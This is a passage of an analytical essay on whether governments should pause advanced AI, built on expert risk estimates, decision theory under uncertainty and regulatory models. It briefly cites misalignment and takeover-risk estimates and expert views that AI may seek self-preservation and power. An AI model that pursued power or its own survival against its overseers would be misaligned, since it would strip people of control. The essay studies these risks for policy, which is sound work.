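The opposite extreme is to use only each group's median. The set would then run from about 1 to 25 percent if it left out the AI Futures Project, whose figure comes from one small team. But a median hides disagreement within a group. In Grace's survey, the median answer to the broadest question was 5 percent and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of the researchers must have given at least 19 percent.

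A trimmed range, which drops the highest and lowest answers, accounts for that spread without letting one person determine the result. A range of 1 to 25 percent would cover most of the middle half of Grace's answers, the panel's medians for 2100 and Samotsvety's estimate. That seems a reasonable core range, with the full range as a check on it. Its main weakness is leaving out the 75 percent estimate of the risk if nobody slows down. The other figures come from more people, but most of them answer a question less directly related to the decision. A government that used the core range would need a reason to reject the AI Futures Project's arguments, because an estimate can be right even if few people share it.

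*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers that 241 language models from 33 developers gave to Grace's question. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from much the same writing, probably including reports of the human surveys, so counting them as 241 experts would make expert opinion look far more settled than it is.

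The set of probabilities should include every weighted average of the experts' answers if it represents the possible opinions of a government that doesn't know how much to trust each expert. If it represents only opinions that somebody holds, the gaps between the answers should stay. The choice makes little practical difference for p alone in the core range, because so many researchers gave answers between 1 and 25 percent.

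Replacing experts' probabilities with a single average loses a lot of information. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1 percent and a tenth puts it at 90 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 9.9 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 2 percent. If the threshold for pausing were 5 percent, the choice of method would decide the policy, because only the mean exceeds it. Nine of the ten experts would oppose a pause based on the mean, and none of them puts the risk at 9.9 percent.

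### Nobody has asked how fast waiting helps

None of these surveys asked how much a year of waiting would lower the risk. Gan notes that no one has measured this directly either, so even people who agree on the probability p don't know how long a delay would be best.

Grace's survey hints that what experts want doesn't depend on p alone. Asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent of the researchers chose slower (only 5 percent chose "much slower"), 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. In the question, any change in speed affected all projects equally, so fear of losing a race cannot explain the answers. Some researchers may doubt that extra time would help, and others may put a high value on the benefits.

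The panel's figures of 2 and 10 percent compare a world where AI progress is slow with one where it is fast. Progress could be slow because advanced AI turns out to be hard to build, which a pause would not bring about, so the figures don't measure the effect of slowing down. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. This suggests that s is above zero but doesn't show how large it is.

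Lifland, the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, have estimated the risk under policies that allow different amounts of time. If the risk falls from p to p′ over t extra years, the implied annual rate of decline is s = (1/t) × ln(p/p′).

| Estimate | Change in policy | Takeover risk | Extra time | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | From a race to a verified international slowdown | 75% to 28% | 5 years | 0.20 |
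| Lifland | From a race to domestic regulation | 75% to 55% | 6 months | 0.62 |
| AI Futures Project | From full speed to a limit on risk | 75% to 40% | 1 year | 0.63 |
| Greenblatt | From almost no safety effort to international cooperation | 75% to 7% | 10 years | 0.24 |

The extra year in the third row is Gan's assumption, which also produced the rapid safety progress in Gan's models of racing countries. All four rates would favor waiting at moderate risks, but they probably overstate what time alone achieves, because the policies also differ in effort, openness and oversight. In Lifland's figures, for example, if the leading company used some of its lead for safety, the transition to very powerful AI would take only about a tenth of a year longer than in a race, yet the risk would fall from 75 to 60 percent. If time alone caused that drop, s would be 2.2, meaning that the risk would fall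 by almost 90 percent a year, so the extra effort must account for most of the difference.

The estimates also come from a small group, since Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The estimates are for time spent with AI that can already automate much of AI research, which may be far more useful than time spent with today's models. Researchers who put the risk at 5 percent have given no comparable figures.

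A survey could fill the gap by asking experts for the chance of catastrophe from a launch now and from a launch after a one-year pause with specified safety work. An expert who answered 20 percent for the first and 17 percent for the second would have an s of about 0.16.

### Beliefs that come together

Suppose such a survey found that estimates of p ran from 20 to 80 percent and estimates of s from 0.02 to 0.30. The people who give high estimates of one may give low estimates of the other. If the credal set includes every combination, it forms a rectangle on a graph of p against s, and some of its corners may not match any respondent's estimates.

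In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask for probabilities. Their beliefs about AI clustered into two views. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think that people can always switch it off, and wanted it sooner. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and favored more caution. About 63 percent of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as power and survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Many of the correlations were modest, so the two views are tendencies rather than distinct groups, and only one in ten people contacted replied.

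p and s could be linked in a similar way. Yudkowsky combines a very high p with little faith in present methods, which suggests a low s, while Amodei combines a much lower p with optimism about what an extra year or two could achieve. If one expert has a p of 80 percent and an s of 0.02, and another has a p of 20 percent and an s of 0.30, their thresholds for waiting in Bostrom's basic model are 54 and 7 percent, so both should favor a pause. The rectangle would also include a p of 20 percent with an s of 0.02. Someone with those values should oppose a pause, so the rectangle would hide the two experts' agreement even though neither of them holds that combination.

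Averaging the two experts' estimates with equal weight gives a p of 50 percent, but the risk initially falls at a rate of 0.076, which is lower than the 0.16 midpoint of their two rates. The second expert's fast progress applies to a small risk, so it has less effect on the combined rate.

The size of the benefits may also be linked to p, because an AI powerful enough to cure most diseases may be powerful enough to take over. In Grace's survey, 64 percent of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to follow its questions about risk with a round on AI's benefits. Comparing each panel member's answers in the two rounds would show whether the people who expect the most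 harm also expect the largest gains.

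## Is a pause best on every expert's estimate?

The answer depends on whose interests count. If only people alive now count, a one-year pause is best on some plausible estimates and launching at once is best on others. If future generations count too, the pause is best on every risk estimate from 5 to 75 percent, though only by a small margin at the low end. Someone who puts the risk near zero should still oppose the pause.

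### One year's pause or an immediate launch

Suppose a government can launch advanced AI today or after a one-year pause. Let p, the probability that AI causes human extinction, range from 5 percent, the median answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers, to 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure for development at full speed. Both figures include disasters that leave people alive, so they are somewhat too high as estimates of p.

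The range for s, the rate at which waiting lowers the risk, is an assumption because no survey has covered it. The range used here is 0.02 to 0.30, which means a year of waiting removes between 2 and 26 percent of the risk. Some published comparisons of policies imply rates above 0.6, but those policies add safety effort as well as time.

With Bostrom's figures of 40 years of remaining life without advanced AI and 1,400 years after a successful launch, the expected years of life per existing person are:

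launch now: 1,400 × (1 − p)

pause for a year: 1,366.4 − 1,365.4 × p × e^(−s)

The pause starts from a slightly lower number because about 2.5 percent of people die during the year. It is better when:

p > 33.6 / (1,400 − 1,365.4 × e^(−s)).

At a risk of 20 percent and an s of 0.10, launching gives 1,120 years and pausing gives 1,119. The table shows the risk at which launching and pausing tie for other values of s. The second row uses the current death rate during the pause instead of Bostrom's. The third row counts all generations and assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

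| Whose interests count | s = 0.02 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, death rate 2.5% | 55% | 20% | 9% |
| Existing people, death rate 0.76% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| All generations | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

These thresholds are slightly higher than the ones for waiting at all. If the risk is only just high enough to justify some delay, the best delay is a few weeks or months, and a full year is too long.

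In the first row, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should launch at every value of s in the range, and someone who puts it at 75 percent should pause at every value. Both options are therefore maximal. This holds whether people with high estimates of p have high or low estimates of s. At a risk of 5 percent, the one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it removed about 47 percent of the risk, which is roughly what the most favorable published comparisons imply.

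The current death rate is the better one to use for a pause this short, and using it narrows the disagreement. At a risk of 5 percent, the pause is then worthwhile if s is above 0.14. At risks above about 25 percent, it is worthwhile at every s in the range. Both options are still maximal, but only people who think the risk is fairly low and doubt that a year would help much should object to the pause.

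When all generations count, the pause is best on every combination of p and s in the set. With a risk of 5 percent and an s of 0.02, however, it raises the chance of a good future by only 0.004 percentage points. If other dangers carried a 0.2 percent yearly risk of extinction instead of 0.1 percent, the threshold at that s would be 9 percent, and the pause would no longer be best on every combination.

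Lower estimates of p would end it too. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, as some forecasters might, should favor a pause only if s is above about 0.10. Yann LeCun's figure is below 0.01 percent. At that level, no value of s could make the pause best, because even a year of research that removed the whole risk from AI would not make up for a year's exposure to other dangers.

The set also leaves out anyone who thinks a pause would make AI more dangerous, for instance by letting a careless rival take the lead. On that person's estimate s is negative, so launching is better on either view of whose interests count. When all generations count, then, a pause is best on every estimate only among people who think waiting makes AI at least a little safer.

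### Does the risk or the ethics matter more?

If only existing people count, at Bostrom's death rate, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and s at 0.10 should launch, because pausing would reduce life expectancy by about 25 years out of 1,330. New evidence about the danger would have to raise their risk estimate above about 20 percent to change that conclusion. Deciding that future generations count would also change it, without any new evidence.

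Counting all generations instead of only existing people divides the threshold by 11 to 22, depending on s. Raising s from 0.02 to 0.30 divides the existing-people threshold by only about 6. With the current death rate, the change in s has the larger effect, dividing the threshold by almost 10, while counting all generations divides it by 5 to 7. Much of the apparent gap between the two ethical views therefore comes from using a death rate that is too high for a short pause.

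For estimates between 5 and 75 percent, whether the disagreement about risk matters depends on the ethical question. Someone who counts all generations can support the pause without settling whether the AI researchers or the AI Futures Project are closer to the truth. This no longer holds once estimates well below 1 percent are included. Published estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000, far more than any of the changes in the threshold, so over the full range the disagreement about risk matters more than the ethical question.

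People can also agree on a pause for conflicting reasons. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 5 percent and counts all generations, while another puts it at 75 percent and counts only existing people. Both recommend the pause. But a government that accepted the first adviser's probability and the second adviser's values would launch, at least if it assumed Bostrom's death rate. Economists call this spurious unanimity. Mudekereza (2025) describes in *Robust Social Planning* how it led economists to doubt that a planner should always follow a unanimous choice. Agreement on a pause is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the people who agree also state their beliefs and values.

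The same range of estimates leads to very different conclusions about never building advanced AI. The next table compares the thresholds for never building it with those for a pause. Jones's figures assume 10 percent growth and a utility curvature of 2, and Growiec and Prettner's figure is for their preferred case.

| Alternative to launching now | Threshold | Best option for estimates of 5 to 75% |
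|---|---|---|
| One-year pause, existing people, s = 0.10 | 20% | Depends on the estimate |
| One-year pause, all generations, s = 0.10 | 1.0% | Pause on all |
| Never building it, Bostrom | 97% | Launch on all |
| Never building it, Jones, death rate halved | 29% | Depends on the estimate |
| Never building it, Jones, death rate unchanged | 4.9% | Never build on all, barely |
| Never building it, Growiec and Prettner | 0.28% | Never build on all |

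In Bostrom's model, even someone who puts the risk at 75 percent should prefer an immediate launch to a permanent ban, because the launch gives them an expected 350 years of life and the ban gives them 40. The same person should prefer a one-year pause to an immediate launch, so supporting a pause doesn't show that someone wants a ban.

### What the other rules recommend

When only existing people count, some experts' estimates favor a pause and others don't, but the decision rules that always select an option can still settle the choice. Applying them takes only a few numbers, given here as expected years of life per person at Bostrom's death rate.

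| Option | Lowest value in the set | Highest value in the set | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 350 | 1,330 | 258 |
| Pause for a year | 363 | 1,316 | 30 |

Γ-maximin compares each option's lowest value, so it favors the pause, by 13 years. Launching does worst when p is 75 percent, and pausing does worst when p is 75 percent and s is 0.02. If s could be lower than about 0.0075, meaning that a year of pausing might remove less than 1 percent of the risk, the rule would favor launching.

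The choice of the highest estimate matters more. If p ran from 1 to 25 percent, the core range that most of the survey evidence supports, the lowest values would be 1,050 for launching and 1,032 for pausing. Γ-maximin would then favor launching, because the year's pause might achieve almost nothing. It favors pausing on the wider range used here only because that range includes the estimates of people who think catastrophe is likely.

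Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also reports a result by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that, in some sequences of choices, Γ-maximin requires people to pay to avoid free information. A government that planned to learn during a pause but followed Γ-maximin strictly might turn down the results of a free safety test.

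A milder rule, the Hurwicz criterion, gives some weight to the highest value as well as the lowest. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) recommends a version of it because the weights can reflect how cautious people are. The best case is 14 years higher for launching, and the worst case is 13 years higher for pausing. The rule therefore favors pausing if the worst case gets at least 53 percent of the weight. A result this close gives little guidance, and the rule ignores every estimate between the two extremes.

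Minimax regret favors the pause much more clearly. The most we could lose by pausing for a year is about 34 years of a 1,400-year life expectancy, if AI carried no risk at all, whereas launching could lose us 258 years. The 258-year figure assumes a risk of 75 percent and an s of 0.30. That combination is less artificial than it may look, because Lifland's own estimates pair a 75 percent risk with rates of 0.20 and higher.

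Minimax regret would favor launching if nobody in the set thought s could be above about 0.038, which means removing about 3.8 percent of the risk in a year. If s were at most 0.02, the largest regrets would be 13 years for launching and 30 for pausing. With the core range for p and the original range for s, they would be 64 and 33, so minimax regret would still favor the pause even though Γ-maximin would not.

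So far the only pause compared with launching now has lasted one year, which is rarely the best length. At a risk of 75 percent and an s of 0.30, a one-year pause raises life expectancy from 350 to 608 years, but a wait of almost eight years would raise it to 1,076. This causes a problem for two experts who agree that s is 0.10, as adding a five-year pause to the options shows.

| Option | Expert who puts p at 5% | Expert who puts p at 75% |
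|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,330 | 350 |
| Pause for one year | 1,305 | 440 |
| Pause for five years | 1,203 | 678 |

The one-year pause is now best on neither estimate, so it isn't E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither alternative beats it on both estimates. A government choosing among several lengths of pause would therefore have to decide which of the two rules to follow.

### Accepting that either choice is permissible

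Mogensen argues that when both options are maximal, a reasonable person may choose either. His example is a choice between a charity that buys nets to protect children from malaria and one that grants wishes to sick children. Although saving a life seems obviously better, the nets also affect population growth, the economy and perhaps the chance of human extinction, and nobody can say precisely how much or in which direction.

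If the distant future counts, these remote effects matter far more than the lives the nets save directly, so some probability distribution that fits the evidence may favor the wishes. Under maximality, someone who wants only to do the most good doesn't have to prefer the nets. Mogensen claims only that nobody has a clearly better rule for uncertainty this deep. He doesn't insist that maximality is correct, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right.

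The argument could also overturn the unanimous verdict for all generations. The worked case assumes that a pause affects humanity's survival only by making AI safer and by exposing people to other dangers for a year. A real pause would also affect elections, alliances and which companies survive. If, on even one reasonable distribution, those effects raise the risk of extinction by more than the safety work lowers it, a pause is no longer best on every distribution. At a risk of 20 percent and an s of 0.10, they would have to add about 1.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but at the point in the set where the case for a pause is weakest, 0.004 points would be enough.

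The obvious objection is that a government can still make its best guess of each option's total value, including remote effects, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023) sets out this reply in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls it the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive, because assigning a single probability would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

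In the worked case, the best guess about whether to pause depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If every p from 5 to 75 percent and every s from 0.02 to 0.30 were equally likely, the pause would be better by about 59 years of life. If the government used the AI researchers' mean of 16 percent and an s of 0.10, launching would be better by about 7 years. With the same p and s but the current death rate, the pause would be better by about 14 years.

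A defender of best guesses can reply that these numbers are still estimates, even if they are unstable. *Should you go with your best guess?* answers that someone with indeterminate beliefs has suspended judgment, which is different from holding a belief that might easily change. That seems to describe many people who read the AI risk literature. It is less helpful to a minister, who still has to decide. Working out a best guess would at least let other people see which assumption determined the minister's decision.

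### Counting how much of the set favors each option

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) think that maximality gives individual members of the credal committee too much power. They object to requiring a policy to be best on every distribution for the same reason, since a single member could then veto any policy. On that view, it would be better to ask how widely the estimates support a pause instead of whether it is best on every one.

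The domain criterion, an old proposal by Martin Starr, chooses the option that is best on the largest share of the probability distributions. If only existing people count and every combination of p and s in the set gets equal weight, the pause is best on 81 percent of them.

But the share depends on how one measures the set. If each doubling of the risk gets equal weight instead, so that the range from 5 to 10 percent counts as much as the range from 30 to 60 percent, the pause is best on only 57 percent of the set. The share would also change if one counted people. Only about a quarter of the researchers in Grace's survey put the risk above 20 percent, the threshold at an s of 0.10, so most of them should vote to launch.

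Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper version of this worry, which is that weighting the estimates looks very much like assigning each one a probability of being correct. If a government has such probabilities, it can average the estimates into a single p, as the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out. It would then have a best guess after all and would not need a special rule.

They suggest a possible way to avoid this problem. If the evidence supports only an imprecise belief, no distribution in the set is the one correct distribution, so the weights on the distributions aren't probabilities of being correct. They aren't sure that this will persuade people, and it is harder to accept when applied to AI experts' estimates, because Lifland and the median AI researcher seem to be trying to estimate the same danger, and most people would say that one of them is closer to the truth.

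The domain criterion can also split the vote between pauses of different lengths. With equal weight on each doubling of the risk, the one-year pause beats launching by 57 percent to 43. If a five-year pause is available too, the shares become 43 percent for launching, 14 for one year and 43 for five years. Some pause is still better than none on more than half of the set, but launching now ties with the five-year pause for first place. Mogensen and Thorstad address this by counting each distribution in favor of every option that is good enough on it, as in approval voting. A distribution on which five years is best could then count in favor of one year as well. The result would depend on where the government sets the standard for "good enough", and every option would pass if the standard were low enough.

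### Choosing which estimates to keep

A government could also reach a verdict by using only some of the experts' estimates. If it kept only those above 55 percent, pausing would be better at every s in the range, and if it kept only those below 8 percent, launching would be better at Bostrom's death rate. The experts' own agreements put few limits on which estimates it can keep. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarizes a theorem that if a society respects unanimous rankings of options when everyone values the outcomes alike, its set of beliefs must lie within the mixtures of its members' beliefs. Any figure between 5 and 75 percent meets that condition, so the theorem rules out a risk of 90 percent but doesn't help the government choose between 10 and 60 percent.

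Mudekereza, who uses disagreement about AI as the opening example, asks what a planner should do within those limits if all the experts' models might be wrong. Mudekereza proves that in this framework the planner adopts one person's belief and ignores the rest, rather than hedging by blending the estimates. The economist Philippe Mongin called such a person a "probability dictator". The result still holds in the February 2026 revision, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*.

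Refusing to blend the experts' models makes some sense. The planner in this framework regards a mixture of two models as a statistical artifact with less support than either original. For example, averaging estimates of 5 and 75 percent gives 40 percent, which neither expert has argued for.

Mudekereza's planner picks as dictator the expert under whose belief the best available policy yields the most welfare. In the worked case, this rule selects the lowest estimate of p, because launching and pausing both look best if AI is nearly safe. Someone who feared that the experts might be wrong would therefore trust the most optimistic of them. The planner then allows for errors around the chosen belief, but starting from the lowest estimate is hard to defend when the danger is extinction. This is a strong reason to reject the selection step for a decision about AI, whatever its merits elsewhere.

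Mudekereza also considers a stricter condition, which lets the planner use only beliefs that everyone involved shares. Suppose one expert finds any risk from 5 to 20 percent plausible and another accepts 15 to 40 percent, so they share the range from 15 to 20 percent. If s is 0.10, launching is best across that whole range at Bostrom's death rate, and pausing is best across it at the current rate. In either case, the experts' disagreement would no longer affect the decision.

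This method works only if people's ranges overlap, and Mudekereza's theorem also assumes that the people have different values. If no two ranges overlap, the planner again has to follow one person. That is probably the case when one person's estimate is 5 percent and another's is 75. The method also rewards overconfidence, because an expert who insisted on 5 to 6 percent would confine the shared range to those values, while a colleague who admitted being unsure would have almost no influence on it.

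Keeping the whole set avoids these problems. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study groups whose members may themselves be undecided. They describe rules under which society keeps every combination of the probabilities its members find plausible. They also find that a stronger requirement, to respect agreement even among people who have expressed no opinion, in most cases means that one person's tastes determine society's. A government that follows the weaker rules treats all the experts fairly, but when only existing people count, both options are again maximal.

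Dropping an estimate is easiest to justify when its reasoning is flawed, for example because it assumes AI will never progress much further. Dropping one because it prevents a verdict would only hide the choice.

### Defaults and who may impose the risk

Policymakers who can't choose between two maximal options could fall back on a default. A cautious default would favor the pause, because a government can end a pause but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. The best objection, from Bostrom, is that waiting isn't a safe baseline, because deaths during the pause are irreversible too. Anyone who proposes a cautious default therefore has to explain why it should guard against the AI catastrophe rather than those deaths.

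*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* makes a different objection, that a planner's attitude to uncertainty should come from the citizens unless the planner has better information than they do. In its example, Ann is willing to accept an uncertain prospect that could greatly improve her life. If a planner knows this and still chooses the cautious option for her, she loses the expected benefit because of a caution she doesn't share.

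This objection is persuasive for an experimental drug that only Ann would take, but much less so for advanced AI, because Ann can't accept the danger without exposing her neighbors, some of whom would refuse. Mudekereza gives another reason for doubt, the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 argument that a decision rule suitable for an individual may be wrong for a planner. Still, the objection gives cautious governments some reason to find out how much risk their citizens would accept instead of assuming they would accept none.

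Defaulting to the status quo is less neutral than it sounds, because the status quo can be understood in two ways. Preserving it could mean letting companies continue to train stronger models, which favors launching, or keeping the world without superintelligence, which favors the pause. Someone who appeals to the status quo has usually already chosen one of these readings, and needs an argument for that choice.

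Perhaps it matters more who has the right to put others in danger. A launch would expose everyone to the risk, including healthy young people, who have the least to gain from hurrying. Häggström demands majority consent, which would protect them from a decision by a few companies.

A pause also imposes losses, mainly on people who are close to death. If s is 0.10, someone expected to live one more year should prefer an immediate launch unless the risk is above about 95 percent. If a majority votes for the pause, healthy people overrule the dying, who can't opt out of it, just as the young couldn't have opted out of a launch.

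Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This view would favor the pause, because launching a system that then kills people looks like killing, while waiting as people die of disease looks like failing to save them. The distinction is clearest when a company decides to hold back its own model. A legal pause is harder to classify, because a government that stops others from developing a cure is doing more than declining to help. It would have to justify the ban to the patients who might have lived. If the risk were 5 percent and a year of safety work were expected to achieve little, the government would have trouble justifying the ban by existing people's interests alone.

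## Can a policy hold up whichever estimate is right?

When the experts' estimates permit both pausing and launching, a government can still adopt a rule that responds to evidence. Instead of pausing until the end of next year regardless of what researchers discover before then, it could allow stronger models only as fast as tests show them to be safe. People with very different estimates of p might accept this rule, because those who expect good test results also expect it to let development continue quickly. Whether such a rule works depends on how people find out that AI is dangerous and on what a regulator can measure.

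### Learning by waiting

In most of the models so far, waiting makes AI safer. Waiting can also reveal whether AI was dangerous in the first place, as in Bostrom's model of testing before launch. Suppose launching is worth 100 if AI is safe and 0 if it isn't, and never launching is worth 30. If p is 20 percent, launching now is worth 80. A year's wait lowers the value of a successful launch to 97, so if nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth only 77.6. If people find out for certain whether AI is safe, they can launch in the good case and stop in the bad one. Waiting is then worth:

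0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 30 = 83.6.

The information adds 6 points, and waiting is better than launching whenever the risk is above about 9 percent. If researchers detected only half of the dangers, waiting would be worth 80.6, barely more than launching immediately.

Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that they assumed the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. The OECD adds that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, which is true of deaths during a pause.

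Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors using it when a disaster strikes can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's productivity. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely:

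dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where μ is the probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. In their example μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent. After 20 quiet years μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

A planner should adopt the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it, so the least dangerous sectors adopt first. In this model, if the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, adoption begins after about 18 years and full adoption takes about 40. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, adoption begins sooner, after about 9 years, but then spreads much more slowly, and full adoption takes almost 60.

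Faster growth slows adoption because it makes a disaster worse. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year counts for about 71 times its first year's amount. At 3.8 percent growth, it counts for 500 times that amount. Such a planner also loses relatively little by waiting, because most of the benefits are far in the future. The result therefore depends on growth being close to the discount rate and on damages being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

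These figures don't support a 40-year pause on training, because the model covers the use of a technology across the economy and disasters that people survive, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. The model better supports keeping AI out of the most sensitive uses at first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bans the technology elsewhere until a set date. A single tax rate for all sectors could delay adoption but couldn't change which sectors go first.

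### Learning by doing

Their planner learns at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who modelled the race between two countries) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that this assumption matters, because if people discover harms only by using AI, there is a reason to adopt it sooner.

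In the model, a government chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b, and does damage d, larger than b, if AI is harmful. The probability of harm is μ, and the second period has a weight of δ. Using AI at a fraction x of full scale reveals any harm with probability x. If the government can withdraw AI afterwards, it should use it fully in the first period when:

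μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. Without learning, AI is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. With learning, the limit rises to 39 percent. At a 30 percent chance of harm, using AI in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the chance to continue if it proves harmless is worth 0.63.

If nobody can reverse adoption, the effect of learning depends on the starting belief. In the same example, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would use AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but with learning should start at about 69 percent of full scale. Someone who puts it at 28 percent would refuse AI altogether without learning, but with it should start at about 42 percent. The kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, which Gans calls "lab learning", can only delay irreversible adoption or leave it unchanged.

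Which kind of learning matters more depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the real world. That seems right. But people can't learn from an extinction, so learning by doing helps with that danger only if weaker models fail in smaller ways first. A pause on frontier training lets people keep learning from existing models but prevents them from learning about models that nobody has built, which is a real loss if those models behave differently.

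Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a regulator and developers who disagree about the risk. Taxes on harm don't produce the best outcome, partly because the regulator can't observe what the developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, such as beta testing or deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

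### A speed limit that changes with the news

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that raises the level of a technology over time and can't lower it again. The technology is either good, so that society gains more at higher levels, or bad, so that society loses more. The firm and the regulator learn which it is both as the level rises and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to gamble, because it doesn't bear all of society's losses or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how large either difference is.

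Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives a better worst-case guarantee than a tax, a ban above a fixed level or any more complicated policy the regulator could try. The regulator works out how quickly it would raise the technology's level if it ran the firm itself, using only its own information. That path becomes the cap, and it changes as news comes in. The firm may go slower but not faster.

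No rule can guarantee society more than the regulator's own best plan would achieve, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

It is harder to show that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. Suppose the next step up gains society 10 if the technology is good and loses 20 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses only 5. If the regulator puts the chance of "bad" at 20 percent, the step is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to society, so the cap allows it. The firm may have private evidence, but it will hold back only if the chance of "bad" given that evidence is above two-thirds, whereas society would want it to hold back above one-third. So whenever the firm goes slower than the cap, society is better off. If the firm's evidence points to 50 percent, it will take a step that society would reject, but the regulator would have taken the same step without that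 evidence. The full proof also covers firms that hold back to keep their options open, by working backwards from the last period.

A policy that limits the worst case can also give up benefits. If the regulator puts the chance of "bad" at 40 percent, the step has an expected value of −2 and the cap forbids it, even if the firm has excellent private evidence that the technology is safe. The firm would first have to turn that evidence into something the regulator can check.

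A regulator must also be willing to keep to its rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Any other rule with the same guarantee must impose the same cap and let the firm reach it without a penalty, but it could also reward the firm for getting closer to the cap, for example with a tax that falls as the technology level rises. The regulator would later want to remove the reward because it discourages a firm with bad news from stopping early. The theorem doesn't cover a new government with different aims, which could still lift the cap.

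The most important assumption for AI is that the regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is bad. With the payoffs above, an expert who puts that probability at 5 percent would set a cap that allows the step, and one who puts it at 75 percent would forbid it. The theorem protects a regulator who is wrong about the firm but not one who is wrong about that probability, so it doesn't settle which expert's cap to use.

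Two other assumptions could fail. A firm that fears lawsuits might be more cautious than society, and would then stop too early. The model also leaves out rivals that could overtake a firm that obeys the cap. But the result still holds if waiting makes a bad technology good at some rate, which is close to what s measures. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause was premature, and they leave open where the limits should be.

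### Can a government promise both safety and a short delay?

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines the other unknown, how much safety research achieves. Under plans for pacing, a government promises that the chance of catastrophe will stay below some ceiling each month and that the delay will be short enough to keep a rival from taking the lead. Gan asks whether a government can make both promises before it knows how productive the research is.

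The model follows a leading lab through the AI Futures Project's 18-month transition from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. It has three parts:

- **Compute.** The lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50 percent goes to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.
- **Safety knowledge.** A month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of the hazard from every later model. Returns diminish, so putting all the computing power into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.
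- **Hazard.** The monthly hazard is [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S), where F is capability and S is safety knowledge. The two terms are the state and step hazards from Gan's model of racing countries.

At full speed the total risk is 75 percent, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard can be at most 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so development can take at most 30 months.

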